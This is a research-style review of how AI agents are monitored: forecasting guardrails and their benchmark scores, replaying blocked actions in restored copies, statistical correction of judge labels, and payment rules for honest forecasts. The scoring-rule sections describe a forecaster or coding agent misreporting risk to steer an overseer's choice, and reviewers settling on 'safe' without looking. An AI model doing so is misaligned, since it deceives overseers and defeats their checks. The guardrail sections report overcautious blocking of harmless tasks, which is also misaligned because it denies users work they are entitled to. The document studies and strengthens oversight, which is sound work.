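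Both trained predictors learned partly from other models' risk assessments, which can be wrong. In one of SeerGuard's invented examples, a user asks an agent to buy a white T-shirt, and tapping the checkout button is labelled "unsafe" because the payment is unauthorised. It would be sensible to ask the user to confirm the payment, but if a guardrail ends the task at this point, the agent can never buy the shirt.

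### The reported gains

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. They used 100 tasks in ordinary desktop programs from two categories of the OS-Harm test set, and 84 web tasks with planted instructions from the WASP test set. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
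|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| A general safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| HarmonyGuard, which checks rules without forecasting | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

These gains are large, but they provide little evidence about foresight. The planted instructions in WASP are already on the screen when the agent acts. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as involving delayed harm, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of them without any guardrail. SafePred raised this to all 44, but removing its long-term forecast brought the number back to 41. The general safety prompt also raised it to 44, although the agent then completed only one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed harms.

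Yu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness into weighted scores. Solving those scores for their two parts shows what SeerGuard gained and what it cost:

| Agent | Risky tasks refused, without and with SeerGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 49% → 69% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% → 79% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% → 66% | 42% → 34% |

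All three agents do better with SeerGuard if refusing a risky task counts four times as much as completing a harmless one, but GPT-5.1 does worse if the two count equally. The special training explains only part of the gain. When the researchers used the untrained Qwen3-VL as the guardrail for the Qwen3-VL agent, it refused 62% of the risky tasks, though the agent completed only 29% of the harmless ones.

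### Reading labels from the rest of a recording

A developer can test a forecast on a finished run by showing the predictor the run up to an early step, having it predict what will go wrong later, and comparing the prediction with the rest of the recording. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, illustrate this with an agent that inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version containing personal details and then acknowledges that the job is done. At the first step, the correct forecast is "risky" for the third action and "safe" for the other three.

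The same trick produces training data. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, cut simulated runs at important decisions. GPT-5.5 labelled each opening as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised how the risk developed afterwards. This gave 75,180 examples. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, mark the first hazardous step in a run and give each of the steps shortly before it a label of

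exp(−(d − 1)/ρ),

where d is the number of steps to the hazard and ρ sets how quickly the label fades. If ρ is 2, the last three steps before the hazard get labels of 0.37, 0.61 and 1.

The method covers only continuations that occurred. Suppose three in ten possible continuations from some step would leak data. A forecast of 30% would be correct, but the recording shows either a leak or no leak, so a predictor that warns at such steps will look wrong seven times out of ten. A different agent might also have continued differently from the same point.

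The label doesn't show what caused the harm, either. The agent inspected the report two steps before the leak, so Lin and colleagues' formula gives the inspection a high label, even if every safe run also begins with one. To isolate the effect of one action, researchers would have to repeat the run with that step changed, as in Shah's method. Blocked actions have no recorded continuation, so these tests leave them out.

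### Three degrees of reliance

Zhao and colleagues used seven models to examine each stage between a prediction and a safer action. All seven made forecasts about recorded runs, and four also acted as agents in two environments, digital office work and simulated household chores. The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they had no predictor. In the second, they could consult one but were free to ignore its advice. In the third, a predictor checked their actions and blocked any it rated too risky, which the agents then had to revise. By default, the same model served as both agent and predictor.

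The scores for digital work run from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Rule-following: none, optional, compulsory | Task completion: none, optional, compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 |

Optional advice made two of the four agents slightly worse, so safety did not rise steadily with reliance. Compulsory checks improved rule-following for all four, but they also raised the average number of tokens (pieces of text the models read or write) per task from about 135,000 to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many.

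In household work, compulsory checks used 3.2 times as many tokens and helped less. The share of runs that completed the chore and passed every safety check rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and changed little for the other two. Small differences here may be due to chance. When GPT-5.6 Terra was offered an optional predictor, its share fell from 27.5% to 22% even though it never consulted the predictor, so the drop must come from chance or from the offer itself.

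Optional advice may have failed partly because agents seldom requested it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that more capable models were less likely to request such advice. In Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks, agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs. They then changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20%.

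### High accuracy with most of the danger missed

The forecasts for recorded runs looked up to six actions ahead in digital work and three in household work. With longer forecasts, several models' accuracy stayed fairly stable, but their *recall*, the share of risky actions that the predictor recognises, dropped sharply.

Both can happen because risky actions are rare. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of 1,000 actions are risky:

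| Forecast | Risky, warned | Risky, missed | Safe, warned | Safe, passed | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 40 | 10 | 50 | 900 | 94% | 80% |
| Sixth action | 10 | 40 | 20 | 930 | 94% | 20% |
| No warnings ever | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95% | 0% |

The forecast for the sixth action misses 30 more dangers but raises 30 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy doesn't change. A predictor that never warns has the highest accuracy. Developers should therefore compare predictors by recall and by how many of their warnings are correct.

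The decline varied. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall fell comparatively little when it judged the later action directly, and some models' household forecasts recovered at the third action. Predictors could also do better with the rules for the task itself than with general advice or rules extracted from other tasks.

### Replacing the forecast

To find out whether agents use what a forecast contains, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback from the compulsory check. These are the digital results for Qwen3.5-27B:

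| Feedback | Rule-following | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With irrelevant text, the agent kept the whole safety gain but completed fewer tasks. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that decisions don't depend on the forecast's content. That conclusion seems too strong, because this condition kept the predictor's original judgement of whether the action was risky. Blocking actions judged risky may have produced the safety gain, while the explanation may have helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. The pattern also varied between models, and for Gemini, irrelevant text lowered both safety and task completion.

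The reversed forecast presents risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. Rule-following still rose, probably because the agent got so little done. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for rule-following while completing 4.7% of the work.

In the sandbox condition, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result instead of a forecast. Gemini's rule-following rose to 82.4, ten points higher than with normal forecasts, and its completion rose slightly. Qwen and GLM did no better than with forecasts. For those two, errors in forecasting the immediate result were probably not the main problem, since a correct result for one action doesn't prevent a violation several steps later.

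An agent can still take an unsafe action after a good warning. In one household run with ordinary forecasts, the agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching the strip off, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

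### Why the results differ

The rules may explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues took SafePred's rules for each test from the paper that introduced the test, so the rules already specified what would count as a violation. When Lin and colleagues ran SafePred on four other tests, it flagged only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs. Lin's team had little reason to tune SafePred carefully because they were promoting a rival guardrail, but the drop is large.

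The predictor's strength relative to the agent may matter too. In SafePred's main test, Qwen3-Max checked the older GPT-4o, while Zhao and colleagues' agents mostly checked themselves and could repeat their own mistakes. But using a different model is not enough, since Qwen3.5-27B's rule-following rose by eight points when it checked itself and by only three or four when Gemini 3.7 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked it.

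Zhao and colleagues also used general models that had not been trained to produce forecasts for a guardrail. Xiong and colleagues rewarded their predictor both for matching the recorded continuation and for leading to a correct verdict. On a test of long computer tasks, harmful outcomes fell from 84% without a guardrail to 7.5% with one that used forecasts. The rate was 21% when the guardrail had no forecasts and 5.3% when it was given the true continuation. At least in this test, forecasts helped, and better ones would have added little.

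Some of the difference comes from what the tests measure. Three of Xiong and colleagues' four tests report only harmful outcomes, so a guardrail that stopped every action would get a perfect score. The fourth also measures useful work. In that test, the guardrail reduced successful attacks from 16.6% to 5.4%, and the agent completed 68% of the harmless tasks with or without it.

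## Checking cheap labels against a few real outcomes

A judge model or a forecasting guardrail can label thousands of blocked actions in an afternoon, but to find out how often the labels are wrong, a team has to carry out some of the actions. It can run them in a restored copy of the system, let a few blocked actions go ahead, or pay people to carry out the plans. Doing this for every case would be too expensive or too risky. But if the team picks cases at random, it can use a few dozen real outcomes to correct the average of the labels and give it a margin of error.

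### Running the action in a restored copy

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether a model can repair another agent's failed run by changing a single step. The agents did back-office work for an invented online shop, such as refunds and stock corrections. To test a proposed repair, the software re-ran the recorded actions to rebuild the shop as it was just before the chosen step, checking that every result matched the original byte for byte. It then ran the replacement action and had the original agent continue from there five times. The agent also continued five times from its own original action. The repair's score is the difference between the two success rates, so a repair gets no credit for runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway.

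On 62 failed runs, the repairs proposed by the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points. Canale and Soulis had started with 143 recorded runs, both failures and successes, and dropped 40 because the original result did not recur reliably when the agent repeated its own action. A single replay of such a run is weak evidence, so a team labelling a blocked command should compare several continuations in which the command runs with several in which it stays blocked.

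Developers also train agents this way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, returned to as many as four decisions in each run of a coding agent, tried a different action at each one and let the agent finish. They then compared whether the final programs passed their tests, which showed how much the original decision had contributed. Training took 321 hours of GPU time instead of 188. The agent solved 41.7% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 36.7% for an agent given ordinary training for the same elapsed time.

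Saving and restoring a state is fairly quick. In *RippleCP* (2026), a checkpoint of a coding agent's workspace took about 4 seconds to save and 10 to restore, though it left out running processes. Without a saved state, the team has to repeat every earlier step. *RegHarness* (2026) does this when testing code that controls a robot, so testing the tenth step means running the first nine again. Testing each of ten steps once takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps, of which 45 are repeats.

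Deciding what to copy is harder. *Returning to Development States* (2026) notes that copying only the source code leaves out installed packages, databases and running services. For someone's desktop, *TClone* (2026) also lists browser sessions, passwords and whatever the person is doing at the same time.

A copy of a saved state can also look perfect but behave differently from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed procedure. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the position in the stream of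 random numbers that determined which calls would fail. Once they saved that position as well, every copy matched the original run.

A team needs to compare a restored copy with the original run, changing nothing in either, because comparing copies with each other would never have exposed the fault. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the procedure retried failed calls and every run ended the same way. Reusing the same random numbers helps a team work out what would have happened that afternoon. If the team wants to know what tends to happen, it can use fresh ones, and an exact match may not be worth the trouble.

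Outside services are difficult to restore to an earlier state. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) saved a virtual computer before each step, ran three candidate actions on it and recorded the real screens that followed. Fewer than 1% of these screens differed from what the agent later saw, mostly in web page colours and advertisements. But they had to leave out nine tasks that needed Google Drive passwords or that websites blocked as automated traffic. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that include remote state, but restoring a snapshot cannot undo an action's effects on people, such as a customer who has already read an email.

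Nguyen and colleagues also found that showing a judge the true outcome doesn't help much if the judge can't interpret it. When the agent already had a tutorial for the task, showing its judge the real future screens raised one model's success rate only from 57.4% to between 57.5% and 58.0%. The judge often failed to recognise progress or a finished task.

Delayed harm never appears in a copy, because no colleague will look there for one of the forty branches. The team could partly make up for this by searching the deleted branches for work that exists nowhere else.

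This kind of test is unacceptable if the copy still has working passwords and a network connection, because any payment made from it is real. It is also a bad idea for code that might break out of the copy, or for private data that the owner has not agreed to duplicate.

### Letting some blocked actions through

The payments company Stripe had the same problem with card fraud, as Manapat explained in the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Its model blocked payments with a risk score above 50, so Stripe didn't learn which of them were legitimate. Stripe then began to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked.

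In Manapat's illustration, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments. The company releases 5,000 of those, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that the model would block, so the model would have stopped about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

Releasing these payments lets some fraud through. To limit the losses, Stripe released more payments just above the threshold, where the model was least certain, and very few with a score near 100. Manapat suggests thinking of this as a monthly budget for deliberate losses, such as $10,000.

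Persistent attackers can also exploit random release. At a 5% release rate, a thief who tries a blocked card ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat recommends deciding once per checkout session whether to release payments. This also avoids treating ten attempts by one thief as ten independent cases in the statistics.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data on loans that a lender had approved at random to test credit-scoring methods on the full range of applicants. Tests on previously accepted customers alone gave misleading results. Guessing the outcomes of rejected applications improved the scoring models only modestly.

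A released action affects real colleagues and services, unlike one run in a copy. Any delayed harm will appear eventually, but the team has to wait for it. Stripe, for example, allowed 60 days for cardholders to notice and dispute a fraud.

For a coding agent, random release makes sense only when the worst possible result is minor and reversible, such as a failed build on a test server. It is unacceptable when the action could leak secrets, lose data or harm people outside the project. It is also wrong when the monitor blocked the action because the user had not authorised it. The people whose work is at risk should agree to the experiment beforehand.

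The same sampling can find dangerous actions that a monitor allowed. Those actions have already run, so the only extra work is reviewing them. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-checking system that passes most items automatically, sends a random share of those for review and uses the results to estimate how many bad ones it missed.

### Carrying out a sample of plans

Plans are usually the most expensive to check. Si and colleagues paid the researchers who carried out their 43 proposals $20 an hour plus a bonus of $600. The projects took an average of 103 hours, so each cost about $2,660 and all 43 cost about $114,000, not counting computing costs and $50 for each of 181 reviews.

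Participants could choose a topic, but they were randomly assigned a proposal within it, so they could not pick the most promising one. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. Only one of them stopped because of the proposal, which was too vague to carry out. If people had mostly abandoned the bad proposals, the finished projects would have made the whole set look better than it was.

Even carrying out a plan reveals only one of its possible outcomes. A more skilled team might have made the same idea work, and three months is too short to find out whether other researchers will build on it. Some plans rule each other out. For example, a company can't move its only customer database in two different ways and compare the results. Choosing a plan at random and carrying it out is unacceptable if failure would hurt people, or if the person it affects has already refused it.

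### Averaging the cheap labels and correcting them

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few real outcomes with many labels from a judge. Here Y is 1 if an action would do harm and 0 if not, and f is the judge's label for that action, also 1 or 0. The goal is to estimate the average of Y, which is the share of actions that would do harm.

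1. For every action, Y = f + (Y − f), so the average of Y equals the average of f plus the average of Y − f.
2. The team knows f for all N actions and can simply average it.
3. It knows Y − f only for the n actions it has checked. If it chose them at random, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error over all actions.
4. Adding the two gives the estimate: (average f over all N) + (average of Y − f over the n checked).

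The result is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the judge's training data excludes the checked cases. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator", and its correction works like the one in the doubly robust estimator.

The two averages vary independently if the checked actions are separate from the N, so their variances add up:

standard error = √[ Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N ].

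With many cheap labels, the second term is tiny, so the labels help when the judge's errors vary less than the outcomes do. The correction removes any error that is the same in every case.

Suppose a monitor has blocked 1,000 actions and a judge model calls 50% of them harmful. The team runs a random 50 in a copy and finds five false alarms and no misses. The average error is −5/50, or −10 points, so the estimate is 40%. The variance of the errors is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09, and the standard error is

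√(0.09/50 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.045.

Using only the 50 real outcomes, of which 20 were harmful, the team would also estimate 40%, but with a standard error of √(0.24/50), or 6.9 points. It would need about 117 checks to reduce the standard error to 4.5 points without the judge.

Now suppose a different judge flags 60% of the actions, and the 50 checks turn up twelve false alarms and two misses.

| | First judge | Second judge |
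|---|---|---|
| Flagged as harmful, out of 1,000 | 50% | 60% |
| False alarms and misses in 50 checks | 5 and 0 | 12 and 2 |
| Correction | −10 points | −20 points |
| Corrected estimate | 40% | 40% |
| Variance of the errors | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Standard error | 4.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Standard error from the 50 checks alone | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |

The second judge's errors vary as much as the outcomes themselves, so its labels add nothing and even make the estimate slightly worse.

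*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's labels a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1, in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. For the second judge, the best value is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error to 6.0 points. Its labels contain some information, but the plain formula gives them too much weight. In practice the team has to estimate λ from the same 50 checks, so it should expect a slightly smaller improvement.

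These standard errors apply to the kind of action the monitor tends to block. For this batch of 1,000 alone, the first judge's standard error is slightly smaller, about 4.1 points.

The method corrects the average but not the individual labels. About 100 of the first judge's 500 "harmful" labels are false alarms, and the team still doesn't know which ones. This matters if the team wants to train a policy on those labels.

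### Real robots and imperfect simulators

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They took the labels from a simulator and the outcomes from the real arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For every real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions, because one simulated run predicts one real run poorly.

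In the first test, the policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tried it on other objects. They used real results for 60 objects, each from five starting positions, and simulated up to 700 more. Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding the simulated results narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. An interval that narrow would have taken over 25% more real trials without the simulator. For a more general policy called π0, the correlation was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%.

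When the difficult one of π0's four starting positions was left out, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared, although the policy and the simulator were the same. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others but didn't predict the small differences among the easy ones. A simulator that is useful for one set of cases can therefore be useless for a subset of them.

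More simulation doesn't solve this. For π0 with all four positions, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulations, because by then nearly all the uncertainty came from the 60 real comparisons. The guarantee also assumes that the extra simulated objects resemble the real ones. That assumption holds only approximately, because Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from a different collection and removed those with no real counterpart.

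### Choosing which cases to check

Checking only the cases that are easiest to run can bias the estimated harm rate. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 blocked actions depend on outside services that the team can't copy, and all of the first judge's false alarms are among them. If the team draws its 50 checks from the other 600, it finds no errors and reports a harm rate of 50% instead of 40%. It would also report a very small margin of error, making the wrong rate look especially reliable.

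The team should choose the cases with a random number generator before anyone looks at them, and record any it cannot run. It can then give an estimate for the actions it can copy and a range for the rest. Li and colleagues trained only on tasks that gave consistent results when repeated, so their gains may not carry over to less predictable work.

Random doesn't have to mean equal chances. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each case i its own probability pᵢ of a check and use

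estimate = (1/N) · Σ [ fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) · cᵢ/pᵢ ],

where cᵢ is 1 if the team checks the case and 0 otherwise. Since cᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, the factor cᵢ/pᵢ averages exactly 1, and the estimate is unbiased as long as every pᵢ is known and above zero. They set the probabilities in proportion to the size of the error they expect. When every case has the same probability, the formula gives prediction-powered inference again.

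When severe harms are rare, some actions need a higher chance of being checked than others. Suppose a monitor has blocked 10,000 actions, and 40 of them would have destroyed important data. A random sample of 200 would include none of those 40 about 45% of the time. If 200 of the blocked actions are of an obviously dangerous type, such as commands on a production database, the team could instead check 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,800. Each check in the first group then counts for 2 actions, and each in the second counts for 98. If the team finds 20 severe harms in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 40, with a standard error of about 6 for the first group.

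The second group could still contain many severe harms. Finding none in 100 checks is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, or nearly 300 among the 9,800. Oversampling works well only if the team already knows roughly which actions are likely to be dangerous, so the team should keep checking some of the actions that look harmless.

These checks have to take place in copies. When Stripe released payments at random, it had good reason to let through as few of the riskiest ones as possible.

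Very small selection probabilities can make an estimate unstable. When Stripe released one in 10,000 of the payments with the highest scores, each one counted as 10,000 payments, and Stripe's fraud figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the calculation. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports the same problem when a model's uncertainty scores are poor, and proposes a more cautious choice of probabilities. The system in *PinSieve* caps extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but biases it a little. A simple alternative is to set a minimum probability in advance. With a minimum of 1%, no case can count as more than 100 cases.

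### Repeating the check after training

A correction applies only to the kind of behaviour the team sampled. Wan and colleagues note that how much is lost by replacing a person with a cheaper judge depends on how far the new cases are from the judge's training data, and training an agent on the judge's labels changes the cases to be judged.

Suppose an agent trains on the first judge's labels and learns to avoid whatever the judge flags. The flagged share falls from 50% to 20%. The old correction of −10 points would put the harm rate at 10%. But a fresh sample of 50 contains one false alarm and eight misses, so the correction is now +14 points and the harm rate is 34%.

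Stripe continuously recalculated its figures from the latest 90 days of data. *PinSieve* describes thresholds set on one month's data and applied to the next month's. An agent in training can change much faster than that, so the team should draw a new sample after every round, before using the judge's labels for the next round. A sudden change in the flagged share is a reason to check sooner.

Small samples will miss gradual changes. With 50 checks per round, the first judge's correction has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two rounds has one of about 6. The correction would have to move by about 12 points before the team could be fairly sure it had changed. Pooling several rounds gives a more precise figure, but it mixes old and new behaviour. Evidence about harms that take weeks to appear is always out of date, because the agent has changed by the time they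 show up.

The team can use old checks to improve the judge, as Stripe did when it trained new fraud models on the payments it had released. The team then needs new checks to measure the improved judge, because a judge usually makes fewer mistakes on cases it was trained on.

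## Paying for honest forecasts about actions not taken

Random checks show how often a forecaster is wrong. An overseer may also want to reward accuracy, with money for a human expert or training reward for a model. This is difficult when the forecasts influence which action the overseer takes. An overseer choosing between two options can ask for a forecast of each, but will see only how the chosen one turns out. The forecaster may then get more reward by steering the choice than by being accurate.

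### How a good payment rule goes wrong

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is *proper* if reporting one's true belief earns at least as much on average as any other report, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. One strictly proper rule pays one minus the squared error. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the average payment is

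q·[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)·[1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it costs nothing when p = q.

Suppose that option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.1, and the overseer picks whichever has the higher forecast. With honest forecasts, the overseer picks A and the forecaster earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on average. If the forecaster instead reports 0.05 for A and is honest about B, the overseer picks B and the forecaster earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 on average, while the overseer's chance of success falls from 50% to 10%. The false forecast for A doesn't reduce the forecaster's earnings because nobody sees how A would have turned out.

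An expert who is paid for accurate forecasts can earn more when the chosen action has a result that is easier to predict, which gives the expert a reason to influence the choice. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes another version, in which experts earn money by improving on earlier forecasts. For example, a manager is choosing between two developers, and the current forecasts give the first a 60% chance of finishing on time and the second an 80% chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. Only the first forecast needs correcting, so the expert earns nothing if the manager hires the second developer. But if the expert raises the first forecast to 70% and lowers the second to below 70%, the manager hires the first developer and the expert is paid for the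 correction.

A monitor that blocks whatever a forecaster calls dangerous creates a similar incentive. Suppose the forecaster earns nothing for a blocked command and one minus the squared error for a command that runs. If a command has a 50% chance of doing harm, an honest forecast gets it blocked and earns nothing, while a forecast of 5% lets it run and earns about 0.55 on average. If the payment is instead minus the squared error, the forecaster can only lose money on commands that run, so it does best by calling every command dangerous. Adding a constant to a scoring rule doesn't change the incentive in ordinary forecasting, but here it reverses it.

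### Sometimes taking the other option

Chen, Kash and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide the payment by that chance. If d_A and d_B are the probabilities of choosing each option, the average payment is

d_A · (score for A / d_A) + d_B · (score for B / d_B) = score for A + score for B.

The probabilities of choosing each option cancel, as they do in importance sampling, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the choice. Honest forecasts earn 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66 on average. Reporting 0.05 for A reduces the total by 0.45², to about 1.46, whichever option the report makes more likely to be chosen.

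Chen, Kash and colleagues also prove that no strictly proper payment exists if some option has no chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about that option, no outcome will distinguish their forecasts, so each would earn just as much by submitting the other's.

The remedy has two drawbacks. If the overseer takes the option with the lower forecast one time in ten, the chance of success falls from 50% to 46%. When the overseer does take that option, the forecast's score is multiplied by ten. Taking it one time in a thousand would almost eliminate the drop in success, but the score would then be multiplied by a thousand. The average score stays the same, but the largest possible score grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Such rare, enormous rewards would probably make a model's training unstable.

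The overseer can leave dangerous commands blocked, run a random 5% of them in a restored copy of the system, and pay the forecaster 20 times the score for those. The forecaster then earns the most by forecasting honestly for every blocked command, as long as the copy produces the outcome the real system would have and the forecaster can't tell which commands will be checked. Letting randomly chosen low-risk blocked commands run on the real system would also work.

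The calculation assumes that the payment is the forecaster's only incentive. A coding agent that forecasts the effects of its own proposal may also have an incentive to get the overseer to accept it. In the example, where the option with the higher forecast has a 90% chance of being taken, the forecaster could report about 0.3 for both options, with B slightly higher. This lowers the expected payment by 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and raises the chance of B from 10% to 90%, so the forecaster gains if it values B's selection at more than 0.1. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with such an interest, though an overseer would presumably need to know roughly how strong the interest is.

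### Always following the recommendation

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) examines what an overseer can still learn when it can't choose at random and no copy is available. The forecaster recommends an option and predicts its result, and the overseer always follows the recommendation. The forecaster's payment depends on the prediction and the outcome.

They prove that a payment that keeps the recommendation honest can reward accuracy about only one feature of the option's outcome, its average value to the overseer. Paying for anything else, such as an accurate probability of a particular failure, would encourage the forecaster to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. The payment must also be a straight-line function of the outcome's value and never fall as that value rises. This amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the overseer's project.

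For example, the overseer could pay

m·y − m²/2,

where m is the average value that the forecaster reports and y is the value of the actual outcome. The forecaster in effect buys m shares that each pay y, and each further share costs more than the last. It is worth buying until the price of the next share equals its expected value, so the number bought reveals that value. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, honestly recommending A earns 0.125 on average and honestly recommending B earns 0.005. Recommending B and claiming that it is worth 0.5 loses 0.075.

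This payment supports a good decision but provides almost no label for the action not taken. The overseer learns only that the forecaster considers B no better than A. Even for A, an average value of 0.5 could describe a software update that always half-works, or one that either works perfectly or destroys the data.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, so they can't be allowed to bet against it. The overseer also can't pay experts according to how much they change the forecast, as a prediction market does.

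Competition between forecasters can help. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the overseer considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, and one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probabilities, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If one reports 0.05 for A and the other reports 0.5, the overseer takes A and the first loses about 0.20 to the second. The paper proves that the overseer picks the best option in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. But forecasts for untaken options still don't affect the payment, so forecasters have no incentive to be honest or dishonest about them.

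Honest forecasts can also mislead an overseer who asks the wrong question. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) gives the example of choosing between old software and an update, with four possible outcomes. The update has a 75% chance of at least meeting the target, compared with 70% for the old software, but it has a 20% chance of the fourth outcome, compared with 5%. If that outcome is a serious outage, an overseer who asked only about the target would wrongly choose the update, and might never discover that the forecast for the old software was incomplete.

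### Scoring answers against other answers

Some questions have no outcome to check, such as whether a colleague would have missed one of the forty branches. *Peer prediction* methods instead score each person's answer against other people's answers.

Paying reviewers only for agreeing with each other can discourage them from reporting danger. Suppose two reviewers examine blocked commands separately, and each notices signs of danger in 20% of them. The second reviewer notices danger in 40% of the commands where the first does, and in 15% of those where the first doesn't. If the second reviewer reports honestly, then when the first sees danger, reporting it has a 40% chance of matching the second's report, while saying "safe" has a 60% chance.

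In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed treating each reviewer's answer as a forecast of the other reviewer's answer. "Danger" would count as a forecast that the other reviewer says "danger" with probability 40%, and "safe" as a forecast of 15%. The squared-error rule scores that forecast. If the other reviewer is honest, someone who sees danger earns 0.76 on average for saying "danger" and 0.70 for saying "safe". Someone who sees no danger earns 0.87 on average for saying "safe" and 0.81 for saying "danger".

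The overseer has to know the 40% and 15% in advance, and the reviewers have to share those beliefs. Even then, there is a second equilibrium besides honesty, in which both reviewers always say "safe" without looking. Each then earns 0.98 every time, compared with an average of 0.85 for honest work, and a reviewer who switches to "danger" alone earns 0.84. The reviewers therefore have good reason to settle on an answer that contains no information.

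The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't require the overseer to know these probabilities. Respondents give an answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use this version of the score for a respondent who gives answer k:

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

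Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

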